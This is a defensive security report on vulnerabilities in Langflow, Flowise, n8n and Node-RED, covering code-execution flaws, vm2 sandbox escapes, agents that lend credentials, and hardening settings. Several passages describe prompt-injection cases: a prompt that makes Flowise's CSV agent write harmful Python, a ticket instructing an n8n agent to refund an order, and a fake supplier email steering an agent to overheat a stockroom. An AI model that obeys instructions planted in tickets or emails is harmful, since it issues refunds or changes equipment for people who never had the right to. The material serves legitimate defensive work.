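KIberblick knew of no attacks using the new flaws by 3 November, and neither critical flaw was in the KEV catalogue on 30 October. However, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical code-execution flaw in Langflow on 18 October, ten days before IBM's bulletin.

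### What version 1.13.0 changed

Version 1.13.0 fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Unlike earlier fixes to single endpoints, the new default protects people who install Langflow without reading about its settings. Components can still run code, however, and anyone with an account can use them to do so unless an administrator has restricted them. On many servers, a stolen password is therefore still enough to take control.

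Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on 22 October. A team that normally installs the latest small update to its current version would have chosen 1.12.8, which still has all four flaws. IBM offers no workaround for servers that cannot move to 1.13.0.

Owners who relied on automatic login may never have set a password, so the update can lock them out of their own server. Before updating, they should back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, and then prepare the existing account for password login as Langflow's upgrade guidance describes. If they still cannot log in, they should follow the recovery steps in that guidance. Langflow warns that deleting and reinstalling the program can permanently remove their flows.

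The new default can also break deployment scripts. According to the current edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, the command `langflow api-key` works only with automatic login on, so scripts that use it to create a key will fail. They have to log in as a user first and then request a key. Langflow recommends in its version 1.8 notes that users try any new version in a separate environment with imported flows before upgrading the main installation, which would reveal such failures early.

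A configuration file that explicitly turns automatic login on will probably override the new default, so an administrator should check the setting on the running server. The administrator should also test whether the old "langflow" username and password still work. If the server was open to the internet before the update, KIberblick advises treating the stored keys for models and databases as stolen and replacing them. Old superuser tokens should be tested too, because one an attacker obtained the day before the update could otherwise remain valid for almost a year.

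## Flowise and n8n: tool settings that run as code and agents that lend their credentials

Langflow by design runs Python that its users write. In Flowise, a similar builder written in JavaScript, users could also run code by entering it in a field meant for connection settings. In n8n, a user with read-only access could get an agent to run tools with credentials that the user had no right to use.

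### A settings box that ran JavaScript

Flowise's Custom MCP node connects a flow to an outside tool server through the Model Context Protocol. If the shop's courier offered such a server, an employee would paste its connection details into the node as JSON, a text format that holds only data. Flowise converted the text into a program object by passing it to `Function()`, which runs any text as JavaScript code. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), that code had the full privileges of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on a server, so it could read files and start other programs.

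The function that did this was named `convertToValidJSONString`, which suggests it was meant to fix malformed JSON. People who paste settings often leave a stray comma or use the wrong quotation marks, and a strict JSON parser rejects the result. Running the text as JavaScript is a quick way to accept these slips, but it also runs any code the text contains. Version 3.0.6, released in September 2025, fixed the flaw. According to ajking-io's *Cyber Threat Brief* (2026), from a personal security site, Flowise replaced `Function()` with a parser for JSON5, a looser form of JSON that allows such slips but still holds only data.

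Published accounts disagree about whether an attacker needs credentials. Flowise's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025), says the attacker needs an API token, the key that other programs use to call Flowise. But the flaw has a severity score of 10.0, which under CVSS 3.1 is possible only if the attacker needs no privileges, and ajking-io also describes the attack as unauthenticated. It is safer to assume that an attacker needs no token, particularly on a server where nobody has set up a login.

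Sources also disagree about which versions are affected. The advisory lists only 3.0.5, while Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting flowise-components package* (2025) lists every version from 2.2.7-patch.1 up to the fix. A team running 3.0.2 that relied on the advisory could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Assaf Levkovich of the security company JFrog separately reported code execution through the same setting. OSV's *GHSA-hmgh-466j-fx4c* (2025) lists 2.2.7-patch.1 as the last version affected by that flaw.

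### Commands that start a tool server

The node has a second problem that a safer parser does not solve. An MCP server can run on another machine or as a local program that the client starts. In the local case, the configuration names the command to run, so valid settings can start a program the user chooses. IBM reported weak checks on the same kind of command in Langflow.

In Flowise this became CVE-2025-8943. According to GCVE, versions before 3.0.1 did not require a login unless the owner configured one, and Flowise had no roles to limit the feature to administrators. Anyone who could reach a server without a configured login could therefore run operating system commands on it, outside any sandbox.

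Levkovich suggested that Flowise let only administrators configure custom MCP servers, turn the feature off by default, and run the servers in a sandbox. Corgea's *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP* reproduces these suggestions. Flowise later restricted the MCP feature, but GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) reports three ways around the restrictions, which an attacker could combine to run any command. Version 3.1.2 fixed these bypasses in May 2026.

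Adversa AI's *Flowise Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, describes another setting that led to code execution. A caller could change `NODE_OPTIONS`, an environment variable that holds startup options for Node.js, by overriding a file parameter. An attacker without an account could use this to get administrator control inside Flowise's container. The flaw, CVE-2026-41268, has a severity score of 9.8.

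### What VulnCheck saw in April 2026

On 6 April 2026, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded the first known attacks on the JavaScript flaw, according to CSO Online's *Hackers exploit a critical Flowise flaw affecting thousands of AI workflows* (2026). That was almost seven months after the fix. Attackers took only 20 hours to exploit Langflow's public-flow flaw, although a single request could exploit either flaw.

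All the early attacks came from one Starlink IP address, VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon wrote in a post quoted in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. They could be the work of one attacker or a single research project, so they are not evidence of a broad campaign. Condon also wrote that attackers had already used two other Flowise flaws against the same decoys, CVE-2025-8943 and CVE-2025-26319, the second of which let them upload files of their choice.

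VulnCheck counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet. Headlines about thousands of affected workflows come from this count, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody knows how many of the servers ran a vulnerable version. Some would have had the fix, and others may have been decoys belonging to other security companies.

### A JavaScript sandbox in the server's own process

Flowise also lets users write JavaScript deliberately, in a Custom Function node or a custom tool. The shop might write a few lines that turn an order date into a delivery estimate. Flowise ran such code in vm2, a library meant to confine JavaScript, but vm2 runs the code in the same process as the server. The operating system keeps each process, or running program, out of other processes' memory, but there is no such barrier within a process, so vm2 itself has to block every route from the user's code to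 the server's objects.

Luke Jahnke and Alex Brown of the security company elttam found an attack that did not require a bug in vm2. They explain in a report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wg86-r78f-74mp* (2026), that Flowise let confined code use three outside libraries, including moment, which formats dates and can load a file with the month names of another language. An old version of moment let callers name a file anywhere on the disk, and moment's developers had fixed this by rejecting names that contain slashes.

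The check looks for slashes by calling the name's own search function, which every JavaScript string has. That works when a web application passes on text from a visitor. But code in the sandbox can pass an object that looks like a string and has its own search function, written to make any name pass the check. Moment then loads the file the attacker named and runs it as part of the server, outside the sandbox. The attacker can put a suitable file on the disk beforehand through Flowise's ordinary document upload.

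This flaw, CVE-2026-69253, has a severity score of 9.0 and affects versions up to 3.1.2. An attacker must log in to exploit it. Installing a newer vm2 would not have fixed it. Jahnke and Brown say their first report was closed because it was misread as being only about an outdated copy of vm2.

Flowise's development version had meanwhile moved most custom code to E2B, a sandbox outside the Flowise server, and would not run that code without an E2B key. Three components that let one flow call another stayed on vm2, a weaker sandbox, which Flowise's source selects with `useSandbox: false`. These components inserted a web address from the node's settings into a short program. Flowise's check of the address ignored anything after a `#` sign, so a user who could edit the flow could put code there and again make a setting run as code.

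vm2 has had many escapes of its own. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes one with a severity score of 10.0, in a configuration copied from vm2's own instructions. The configuration lets confined code load files only from the project's folder, but that folder normally contains vm2 itself, and by default vm2 loaded such files without confinement. Version 3.11.7 blocks the attack that GitLab reported, but a developer who allows too broad a folder can still be vulnerable. As in Flowise, the way out was a library that the sandbox permitted.

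### What a separate process changes

GitLab recommends running untrusted code in containers or separate processes. The server then sends the code and its input as plain data and receives plain data back, so the two programs share no objects. The trick with `moment` would still load the attacker's file, but only into the process that runs the user's code. To go further, the attacker would need another flaw, perhaps in the operating system or in the container's setup, as in the AutoGPT escape.

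The separate process must also have access to little that an attacker could use. Node.js normally copies the server's environment variables, including any keys stored there, to each process it starts. Unless the developer removes those keys, code in the separate process can read them. The process should also run under an account that cannot read the server's files, and a firewall should block it from internal services it does not need.

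Jahnke and Brown recommend isolated-vm, a library that gives each piece of code its own area of JavaScript memory. This removes the shared objects that make vm2 hard to secure, but the code still runs inside the server's process, so a bug in the JavaScript engine could expose the server. E2B runs the code in a sandbox off the server, so the shop has to send the sandbox any order data the code needs.

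Another Flowise flaw is in its CSV agent, which has a model write Python to answer questions about a table. Flowise runs that code in Pyodide, the browser version of Python, but on the server, which makes harmful code more dangerous. According to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), an attacker could word a prompt so that the model wrote harmful Python that got past Flowise's list of forbidden patterns. The attacker needed no account, only access to a flow with this agent.

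That flaw is CVE-2026-70477, with a severity score of 9.8. Adversa AI lists two similar bypasses in Flowise's CSV and Airtable agents, under separate CVE numbers. Forbidding more patterns would be a poor defense against another bypass, for the same reasons that filters in front of `exec` failed in LangChain and PandasAI.

An owner who installed only the well-publicised 3.0.6 update would still have most of these problems:

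| Flowise flaw | What ran | Access the attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-8943 | A command in the MCP settings | None, if the owner had set no login | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2025-59528 | JavaScript in the MCP settings | An API token or none; accounts differ | 3.0.6 |
| GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q | Commands that bypassed the MCP restrictions | Not stated in the notice | 3.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-69253 | JavaScript that escaped vm2 | A login | 3.1.3 |
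| CVE-2026-70477 | Python written by the model | Access to a flow with a CSV agent | 3.1.3 |

### A read-only user and an agent with a database tool

An n8n project groups workflows (n8n's name for flows) with the credentials they use. A Project Viewer can look at the project but is not supposed to run anything in it. In July 2026, n8n disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-65015, that let a viewer do so by chatting with one of the project's agents.

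Suppose the shop builds an agent in n8n that answers staff questions about orders. It has a database tool, and the project stores a database login that can change orders as well as read them. Tom, a seasonal worker, is a Project Viewer. He asks the agent to mark order 4471 as refunded:

1. n8n checks whether Tom may chat with the agent. The permission for this is `agent:execute`, which viewers have.
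2. The model reads his message and returns a call to the database tool.
3. n8n runs the tool with the project's database login. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-65015* (2026), it did not check whether the user was allowed to run nodes or use those credentials.
4. The database receives a valid login and changes the order. Its own log shows the project's account, so the shop would need n8n's records to connect the change with Tom.

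Tom never sees the password and doesn't need it. He doesn't have to trick the model either, because the agent is there to answer staff requests and cannot detect that he has read-only access. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-65015*, he could have used the same gap to run commands on the n8n server if the project had a tool for operating system commands. SecureLayer7 presents a sample attack as working but notes that it derived the attack from the advisory, so the sample is not evidence that anybody had exploited the flaw.

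n8n's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-x5vx-c2c8-m3w9* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2. It assumes that an attacker could read a lot of data but change only a little and could not stop the service. The ratings in NVD's *CVE-2026-65015* (2026) assume serious damage of all three kinds, which works out to 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. For Tom's agent the higher figure is more realistic, since the login can change every order. With a read-only database login, the lower one would fit better.

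The fix is in versions 2.30.1 and 2.29.8. According to SecureLayer7, n8n now checks that the user is allowed to both execute workflows and read the credentials before it runs a tool. NVD's record lists every version before 2.30.1 as vulnerable, so a scanner that relies on it may wrongly flag 2.29.8.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of flaw a confused deputy, a term that David C adapted to describe language models. n8n used its own privileges to carry out Tom's request without checking whether he was entitled to the result. It had access to his login status and role, but checked only whether he could talk to the agent.

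This mistake is easy to make with agents. In an ordinary application, a developer writes a separate page for refunds and normally puts a permission check on it. An agent puts all its tools behind a single chat box, so a permission check on the chat box looks sufficient, but anyone allowed to chat can then do everything the agent can do.

n8n's repair compares the user's rights with the requested action before running it. The shop could also have the agent log in to the database as the person who is chatting, with an account that has only that person's rights. Tom's request would then fail at the database even if n8n forgot its own check. This requires an account for each user or role, and many outside services offer only one key per company.

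Neither remedy is enough to stop a prompt planted in a ticket. A manager might ask the agent to summarise new tickets, one of which contains a customer's instruction to refund an order. If the model follows that instruction and calls the refund tool, n8n runs it because the manager is allowed to issue refunds. n8n can check the logged-in user's role, but it has no way to look up who wrote the text that led the model to call the tool.

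OSV's *CVE-2026-65594* describes a related n8n flaw that appeared in version 2.27.0. An attacker could run a workflow in its owner's project with the owner's stored credentials, choose the inputs for its tools, and read the results. Langflow had the same problem when it let users run other people's flows. Both products treated a request to run a flow as though the flow's owner had made it.

### The January flaw and n8n's stored credentials

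CVE-2026-21858, published on 8 January 2026 and nicknamed Ni8mare, did not require the account or the agent with tools that Tom needed. The entry *n8n* from Pentest-Tools, a security-testing service, describes the flaw as remote code execution without a login and offers customers an automated attack that demonstrates it. The entry also records that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Checking permissions on every tool call would not have helped against an attacker who already controlled the server running those checks.

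An attacker who controls the server can also decrypt n8n's stored credentials. n8n encrypts passwords and keys before writing them to its database, so someone who steals only a copy of the database cannot read the shop's logins. n8n generates the encryption key when it first starts, unless the administrator supplies one in the environment variable `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY`.

A workflow that looks up an order has to send the real password to the order database, and it may run when no employee is present, so the server needs constant access to the encryption key. An attacker who can run code with n8n's permissions can read that key and decrypt the stored credentials. They could also add a workflow that uses the order database and have n8n log in for them, without decrypting anything themselves.

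According to Adversa AI, Flowise encrypts credentials with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, and decrypts them when a flow runs. This encryption did not protect credentials against two flaws. Adversa AI reports that Flowise's file-reading tool accepted any path on the server, so a logged-in user could copy the encryption key and the database without running any code. The other flaw, CVE-2026-41266, exposed stored API keys to anyone who knew a flow's identifier.

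Encryption is still useful for backups if the shop keeps the key elsewhere. On the running server, the permissions of each stored login matter more. If the order lookup uses a database account that can only read orders, an attacker with full control of n8n can copy the orders but can't issue refunds through that account. After a break-in, the shop has to replace every credential the builder held, including those no flow had used for months.

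### What Intruder's survey counted

Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes how the security company Intruder looked for AI software that strangers could use without logging in. Marr's team searched Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or resembled popular AI tools. They found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services.

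| Software | Instances found | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, which runs language models | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | More than 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

The team sent "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model and counted those that answered. Marr also found open n8n servers but doesn't report how many.

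Marr concludes that this software is more exposed and misconfigured than any other that Intruder has investigated. He publishes no figures for other software, so readers cannot check the comparison. His results also vary widely between products: nearly a third of the Ollama servers answered requests without a login, but fewer than 4% of the Flowise servers exposed their flows. The survey tested for open access, and servers that required a login may still have run versions with known flaws. Marr reports that over 90% of the instances of one AI tool had serious known vulnerabilities, but he does not name the tool or say how many instances his team sampled.

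The choice of names also limits the result, which Marr acknowledges is "merely a slice" of the internet. A Flowise server at a bare IP address, or at a name such as "support", would not appear. This may explain why VulnCheck counted about five times as many Flowise servers. Applying Intruder's 3.5% to VulnCheck's 12,000 to 15,000 servers would give an unreliable estimate of around 420 to 525 open ones, because people who give a server an obvious name may configure it more or less carefully than others do.

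Even a small number of open servers can expose many businesses. One Flowise instance belonged to a company that ran chatbots for other companies, and visitors could see the instructions for each customer's bot. Flowise listed the stored credentials but hid their values. As Marr points out, a visitor could still have used the bot's tools to get data with those credentials. The server also had tools for writing files and running code. Tom's agent lent out credentials in the same way, but visitors to this server did not need an account.

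### Current defaults and the settings to change

The first thing to check in Flowise is whether it requires a login, because published descriptions of the default conflict. GCVE's record lists the missing login only for versions before 3.0.1, while Adversa AI still describes authentication as off by default and tells owners to set `FLOWISE_USERNAME` and `FLOWISE_PASSWORD`. An owner can check a particular server by opening its address in a private browser window. If the editor appears without asking for a password, anyone who can reach the address can use it.

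Adversa AI lists several more insecure defaults in Flowise. Any website can send requests to it through a visitor's browser unless the owner lists trusted sites in `CORS_ORIGINS`. Tools run without human approval, and Flowise can pause for approval only at certain types of node. It logs what each flow did but does not alert anyone to suspicious activity, so the owner has to send the logs to a separate monitoring system. It also allows community nodes, which are third-party packages with the same risks as any other installed package.

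The sandbox needs a separate test after an update to 3.1.3. Adversa AI describes E2B as optional, but the development code that Jahnke and Brown examined blocked most custom JavaScript without it. An administrator can remove the E2B key on a test server and run a harmless custom function. If the function still runs, it is running outside E2B, most likely in the server's own process.

Corgea's *n8n* reproduces n8n's advice for the July flaw, which includes disabling Execute Command and SSH, the nodes that run operating system commands, "if they have been re-enabled". That wording implies that current versions ship with both nodes off. Administrators who do not use n8n's agents can remove `agents` from the `N8N_ENABLED_MODULES` setting, and those who do should review who belongs to each project that has an agent. n8n describes these measures only as a temporary substitute for the update.

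A team can test the update with a viewer account and an agent whose only tool reads a harmless test table. If the viewer asks the agent for a row and receives it, n8n is still letting viewers use the project's credentials through the agent.

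## Node-RED: an open editor, privileged nodes and flows offered to a model as tools

The editor in a fresh Node-RED installation still does not require a password, and anyone who opens it can run commands on the machine. Langflow dropped a similar default in October 2026. Machines running Node-RED often control equipment such as heaters, pumps and alarms, so a mistake or an attack can also do damage outside the computer.

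### How messages move through a flow

Suppose a Node-RED flow on a Raspberry Pi controls the electric heater in the shop's stockroom. A sensor reports the temperature once a minute. An input node puts each reading into a message, a JavaScript object that usually carries its main content in a field called `payload`. The message travels along a wire to a function node, where a few lines of JavaScript compare the reading with the setpoint, or target temperature. The function node then sends a message to a node that switches the heater on or off.

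Flows can also contain exec nodes, which run operating system commands with the permissions of the account that started Node-RED and pass the output to the next node. If that account can read the order files or restart the server, a flow with an exec node can do the same.

Node-RED runs all its flows in a single Node.js process, which also serves the editor, so one flow can stop the others. Aikido's *@node-red/nodes is vulnerable to Denial of Service (DoS)* (2026) describes a bug in the node that sends web requests that let a malformed reply from an outside server shut down the whole runtime. If the shop had used that node to look up courier prices, such a reply from the courier's server would have stopped the heater flow too. Version 4.1.3 fixed the bug. A function node stuck in an endless loop can have a similar effect, and according to Node-RED's *Configuration*, function nodes have no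 time limit by default.

### From the Deploy button to a command on the host

When a user clicks Deploy, the editor sends the flow to the runtime through the admin API, a set of web addresses that programs can use to control Node-RED. A reply in the forum thread *Cryptomining Malware Infecting Node-RED servers* explains that every action in the editor goes through this API, including the installation of new nodes, and that writing such a request by hand is "fairly trivial", so an attacker doesn't need to open the editor. *State of the Software Development Life-Cycle for the Internet-of-Things* (2018) notes that people can export a flow as JSON and deploy it on other servers. An attacker with a list of open servers could deploy the same flow on each of them in this way.

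A malicious flow can consist of one node that starts it and an exec node that runs the attacker's command. Both nodes work as intended, so there is no flaw to patch. Removing the exec node would not help much, because by default anyone who can edit flows can also install other nodes.

According to Node-RED's security guide, anyone who can reach the server's IP address can by default open the editor and deploy changes, which is suitable only on a trusted network. A fresh installation also uses unencrypted HTTP, sets no password on the web addresses that flows create, and accepts connections on all of the machine's IPv4 interfaces. Version 5.0, released in June 2026, strengthened OAuth logins, which rely on an outside account such as GitHub, and removed the default rules for other websites' requests to the admin API. Node-RED (2026) does not list a default login among the changes.

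The same default counts as a critical vulnerability when a manufacturer ships it inside a product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41656* (2025) gives a severity score of 10.0 to a flaw in devices shipped without Node-RED's login configured, which let a stranger run commands with high privileges. Someone who installs Node-RED at home gets the same open editor, but no CVE covers it, so a search of vulnerability databases misses the most important weakness in many Node-RED servers.

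### The settings that close the editor

Most of Node-RED's security settings are in a file called `settings.js`, and it is easy to edit the wrong copy. Node-RED copies the file from its installation folder to the user's folder when it first starts, as Nicholas O'Leary explained in reply to a question from Sen (2016), *settings.js in Node-RED*. An owner who later adds a password to the original may find the editor still opens without one.

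| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `adminAuth` | Not set | Login for the editor and the admin API |
| `httpNodeAuth` | Not set | One username and password for the web addresses that flows create |
| `uiHost` | `0.0.0.0`, all IPv4 interfaces | Where Node-RED accepts connections |
| `httpAdminRoot` | `/` | Path of the editor and the admin API; `false` turns both off |
| `disableEditor` | `false` | Whether Node-RED serves the editor page |
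| `credentialSecret` | A key that Node-RED generates | Encryption of stored credentials |
| `externalModules` | Installation allowed | Which packages users can install or load |

The owner should set `adminAuth` first. It takes a list of users, each with a password hash and permissions. The security guide's example uses the username "admin" and the password "password", which attackers will guess at once if the owner copies the example unchanged. The owner can check the result by requesting `/auth/login`. According to Node-RED, an empty object in reply means that the API needs no login.

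The permission `*` gives full access and `read` gives read-only access. There are also finer permissions such as `flows.write`, but anyone with `flows.write` can deploy an exec node and use it to run commands on the host with Node-RED's own privileges. The owner can also define a default user, whose permissions apply to everyone who has not logged in. If the default user has read access, strangers can see the code in the function nodes and any passwords typed there. A login lasts for seven days unless the owner shortens it with `sessionExpiryTime`.

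`httpNodeAuth` is easy to confuse with `adminAuth`, which protects the editor. `httpNodeAuth` protects the addresses that flows create with the HTTP In node, such as one where the shop's agent requests a return label. Neither setting protects both, so a shop that uses the editor and these addresses needs both settings. Without HTTPS, anyone who can observe the network traffic can read either password.

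An owner can set `uiHost` to `127.0.0.1` so that only programs on the same machine can connect. But the editor and the flow addresses share a port, 1880 by default, as FlowFuse's *Node-RED Port (localhost:1880)* explains, so the change would also cut off an agent on another machine. A participant in the forum thread *Nodered hacked by adding invisible nodes* pointed out that once the owner opens the setting to let in a laptop, Node-RED also accepts whatever comes through the router. A firewall can let in the laptop and block the traffic from the router.

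Turning on `disableEditor` removes only the editor page and leaves the admin API running. One participant in the same thread was alarmed that customers might still be able to reach the flows on installations where the editor was off. Setting `httpAdminRoot` to `false` turns off both the editor and the API, which suits a device whose flows rarely change. Moving the editor to another path, such as `/staff`, hides it only from casual visitors.

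If the owner does not set `credentialSecret`, Node-RED generates a key and warns at startup that losing it makes the stored credentials unrecoverable. Owners often discover this when they restore flows on a new machine without the key. Version 5.0 further complicates backups by creating new credentials files next to the flows file, which may not be in the user's folder. As with n8n, encryption does not protect the credentials on a running server.

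`externalModules` has separate rules for nodes that users install through the editor and for packages that function nodes load. An owner who turns off only editor installs may leave function nodes able to load packages. Allowlists and denylists can restrict which packages are allowed, but they do not limit what a package can do once Node-RED loads it. Someone with an exec node may also install packages from the command line or rewrite `settings.js`. The forum guide *Protecting Node-RED from itself* therefore advises owners to use the operating system's file permissions to stop Node-RED's account from changing that file. It advises the same for the package folder if flow editors do not need to install nodes.

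### What owners found on compromised servers

Node-RED's forum has many accounts from people who found somebody else's nodes in their editor. The notice *Malware Infecting unsecured Node-RED servers* reported a growing number of unsecured installations on which attackers had deployed flows that mined cryptocurrency, and described wiping the machine as the only safe fix. After reading about malware on Node-RED servers, a member of the OpenEnergyMonitor community, which builds home energy monitors, checked the password-protected installations they could reach and reported in *node-RED virus >> emoncms image file* that none were infected.

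In *Nodered hacked by adding invisible nodes*, a thread active until January 2024, the owner of a Node-RED instance found nodes that did not show on the screen. Another participant described the same pattern on "dozens" of unsecured servers, where an exec node in the bottom right corner of a flow downloaded a script. The identifier of one planted node did not look like those the editor creates, so a program had probably sent the flow through the admin API.

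How the attacker got in is less certain. The owner said the editor had an eight-character password and used HTTPS. Some participants suspected that a program had guessed the password, while others doubted that anyone would go to that trouble. The owner had not kept the settings file, so nobody could check whether the login had worked.

In the July 2025 thread *Node Red starts mining Monero coins without my consent!*, a server owner stopped a mining program, but it returned with each deployment. The server was on the internet with a password but without HTTPS. Again, nobody established how the miner got in. A user in the earlier thread tested their own server and found that it locks a username for ten minutes after repeated failed logins, although someone replying in the July thread claimed that Node-RED does nothing about them. The lock slows password guessing but also lets an attacker lock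 out the owner.

A report from July 2026, *My flows disappears and is remplaced by another one without any*, concerns a Raspberry Pi that ran a home alarm. Four nodes, including "get cmd" and "executable", had replaced the owner's flows. The names suggest a flow that accepts commands over the web and runs them. The Pi ran Node-RED 5.0, used HTTP and was reachable through a port the owner had opened on the router. When the owner swapped memory cards with a second Pi that was not exposed, the problem stayed with the exposed Pi. That fits an attacker returning through the open port better than malware on the card.

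These accounts show that attackers look for open Node-RED servers and that an attack can disable a burglar alarm. They do not show how common such attacks are. The forum has reports only from owners who noticed something and asked for help, and a mining program or an empty editor is much easier to notice than a stolen password. Nobody knows how many exposed servers went untouched, and the user who mentioned dozens did not explain the count. Some reports may not involve attacks. In *Vanishing flows*, an owner lost flows on a rented cloud server, and the participants considered both an intruder and file system errors as possible causes.

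Forum members recommend reaching the editor through a private network service such as Tailscale, or an access service such as Cloudflare Zero Trust, instead of opening a port on the router. A proposed change to Node-RED's setup command, *let uiHost be set by security question in admin init*, would protect newcomers who ignore this advice by restricting the editor to the local machine if they decline to set a password. The change would not affect existing installations.

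### Flaws that remain after a login

Node-RED has a library where users save pieces of a flow for later use. A flaw published in August 2026 let the library's API accept file names containing `..`, as LangChain's `load_prompt` once did. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71269 Detail* (2026), a read-only user could read files outside the library, and a user with write access could write them. Someone with write access could, for example, add their own key to the file that controls remote logins and take over the machine.

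Lutra Security's *Node-RED Library API Path Traversal Leading to Arbitrary File Read/Write* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and lists every version as affected. The score assumes an attacker with high privileges. That fits writing files, but people with full access to the editor can already run commands and gain little from the flaw. Reading files is more worrying, because owners give read access to people they trust less. If the owner has set up a default user with read access, strangers may be able to read files too.

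In a forum post signed Nick, the project announced versions 5.0.2 and 4.1.12 with "an important security fix" but did not say which flaw it fixed. Owners should install the update but not assume that it fixes the library flaw, and they should limit which files the account that runs Node-RED can read.

Several other flaws affect Projects, an optional feature that stores flows in git, a version-control program. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Node-Red package* describes one from 2021 that let a user with the `projects.read` permission read any file. Aikido's *node-red is vulnerable to Argument Injection* explains that Node-RED versions 0.18.0 to 4.1.10 also passed user-entered names to git without checking them. A logged-in user could enter a name that git treated as an option, including options that run programs. The maintainers say in *Node-RED 4.1.11 released* that they consider this flaw relevant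 only to people who host Node-RED for others and use Projects.

A product that includes Node-RED can also weaken Node-RED's login. FUXA, a program for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, has an optional Node-RED plugin. Corgea's *FUXA Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Node-RED Integration* reports that versions 1.2.8 to 1.2.10 let anyone deploy flows through the plugin without logging in, even when FUXA's security setting was on. Version 1.2.11 fixed this.

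### Why an installed node can do whatever Node-RED can do

A node from the public library is a JavaScript package that Node-RED loads into its own process. If the shop installs a node that draws temperature charts, the node's code can open files, start programs and contact other servers with the same permissions as the runtime. It can also interfere with other nodes, since they share the process's memory. `adminAuth` doesn't prevent this, because the owner installed the package. A safe node may become dangerous through an update, or through a package it depends on, as in the 2026 compromise of the npm package axios.

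Researchers have tried to give each node narrower permissions. Ahmadpanah and colleagues proposed SandTrap in 2021 for JavaScript platforms that run programs in response to events. *In Specs we Trust?* (2025) explains that their approach uses allowlists to restrict which modules and functions a node can reach. The charting node, for example, might be allowed to read messages but not open files or start programs. Somebody has to write an accurate list for each node, and a node that legitimately sends data to an outside server could still send the wrong data.

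*In Specs we Trust?* describes an approach by Ancona and colleagues that records a flow's calls while it runs and compares them with a specification of the expected order. A tool by Ioannidis and colleagues encrypts the information passed between nodes, and another tool enforces access rules.

In 2026 a developer with the username AllanOricil offered NRG Sentinel, a commercial product with a similar aim. In the forum thread *NRG Sentinel, runtime security for Node-RED*, he explains that the product blocks everything by default and that an administrator then grants each node access to particular functions, credentials, messages or network addresses. It is meant to protect against a malicious or compromised package that might alter the runtime or copy messages along a route the editor does not show.

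One user objected that Sentinel would break some custom nodes. The developer replied that this was the goal, since users have to allow what they need. Another user asked who would attack an ordinary installation, whether family, staff, dashboard visitors or people with a login. The answer was an untrustworthy package. That is a real risk, but an owner who uses only a few well-known nodes may find that a permissions file for each one is more work than it is worth.

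Another user, GogoVega, claimed to have bypassed Sentinel with an ordinary node but would not publish the method. The developer objected that a log was not proof and could have come from a misconfigured system. He also reported that his own review had found two more built-in functions that might get around the protection. After he released version 1.0.6, GogoVega wrote that the earlier methods no longer worked but that one bypass remained. Outsiders cannot verify either side's claims, but the repeated repairs resemble the history of vm2, the sandbox in Flowise.

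Separate processes are a simpler barrier. The shop could run the heater flow in one container with only the nodes it needs, and test unfamiliar packages in another that cannot reach the heater. *Protecting Node-RED from itself* recommends containers for installations that serve several customers, with limits on the files and networks each container can reach.

### A heater as a tool

The shop's developer now wants staff to be able to change the stockroom temperature by asking an agent. The developer gives the agent a tool that sends one argument, `celsius`, to an HTTP In node. If the model calls the tool with 19, the flow receives a message in which `msg.payload.celsius` is 19. If the developer wires that message straight to the heater's controller, the value the model supplies determines the room's temperature. A flow behind an MCP node works in much the same way.

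Even without an attack, the model may send the wrong value, for example by converting the number to Fahrenheit and sending 66. An attacker could also email the shop, posing as a supplier, and claim that a new batch of kettles needs storage at 40 degrees. If the agent follows the email, Node-RED receives a valid request from a trusted program.

None of the forum accounts or advisories above describes an attack in which a language model called a flow, so the heater attack is an inference from how the parts work. But the same checks catch a faulty setpoint whether it comes from an attacker, a model's error or an employee's typing mistake.

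The developer could put this code in a function node with two outputs, between the HTTP In node and the heater:

```javascript
const target = msg.payload?.celsius;
const now = Date.now();
const last = flow.get("lastChange") ?? 0;
let problem = null;

if (msg.req.caller !== "stockroom-agent") {
    problem = "This caller may not change the temperature";
} else if (typeof target !== "number" || !Number.isFinite(target)) {
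    problem = "The temperature must be a number";
} else if (target < 5 || target > 22) {
    problem = "The temperature must be between 5 and 22";
} else if (now - last < 10 * 60 * 1000) {
    problem = "The last change was less than 10 minutes ago";
}

if (problem) {
    msg.statusCode = 400;
    msg.payload = { error: problem };
    return [null, msg];
}

flow.set("lastChange", now);
msg.payload = target;
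return [msg, null];
```

The first output leads to the heater and to a node that sends the agent confirmation of the change. The second leads only to an error reply, so a rejected setpoint never reaches the heater.

The caller check depends on `httpNodeMiddleware`, a setting that runs the developer's own code before any HTTP In node receives a request. That code would look up a secret token in the request and record the matching program as `req.caller`. `httpNodeAuth` cannot do this because all callers share its one username and password. The name must not come from an argument, since the model fills in the arguments. Like n8n's role check, this check does not identify who wrote the email that the model read.

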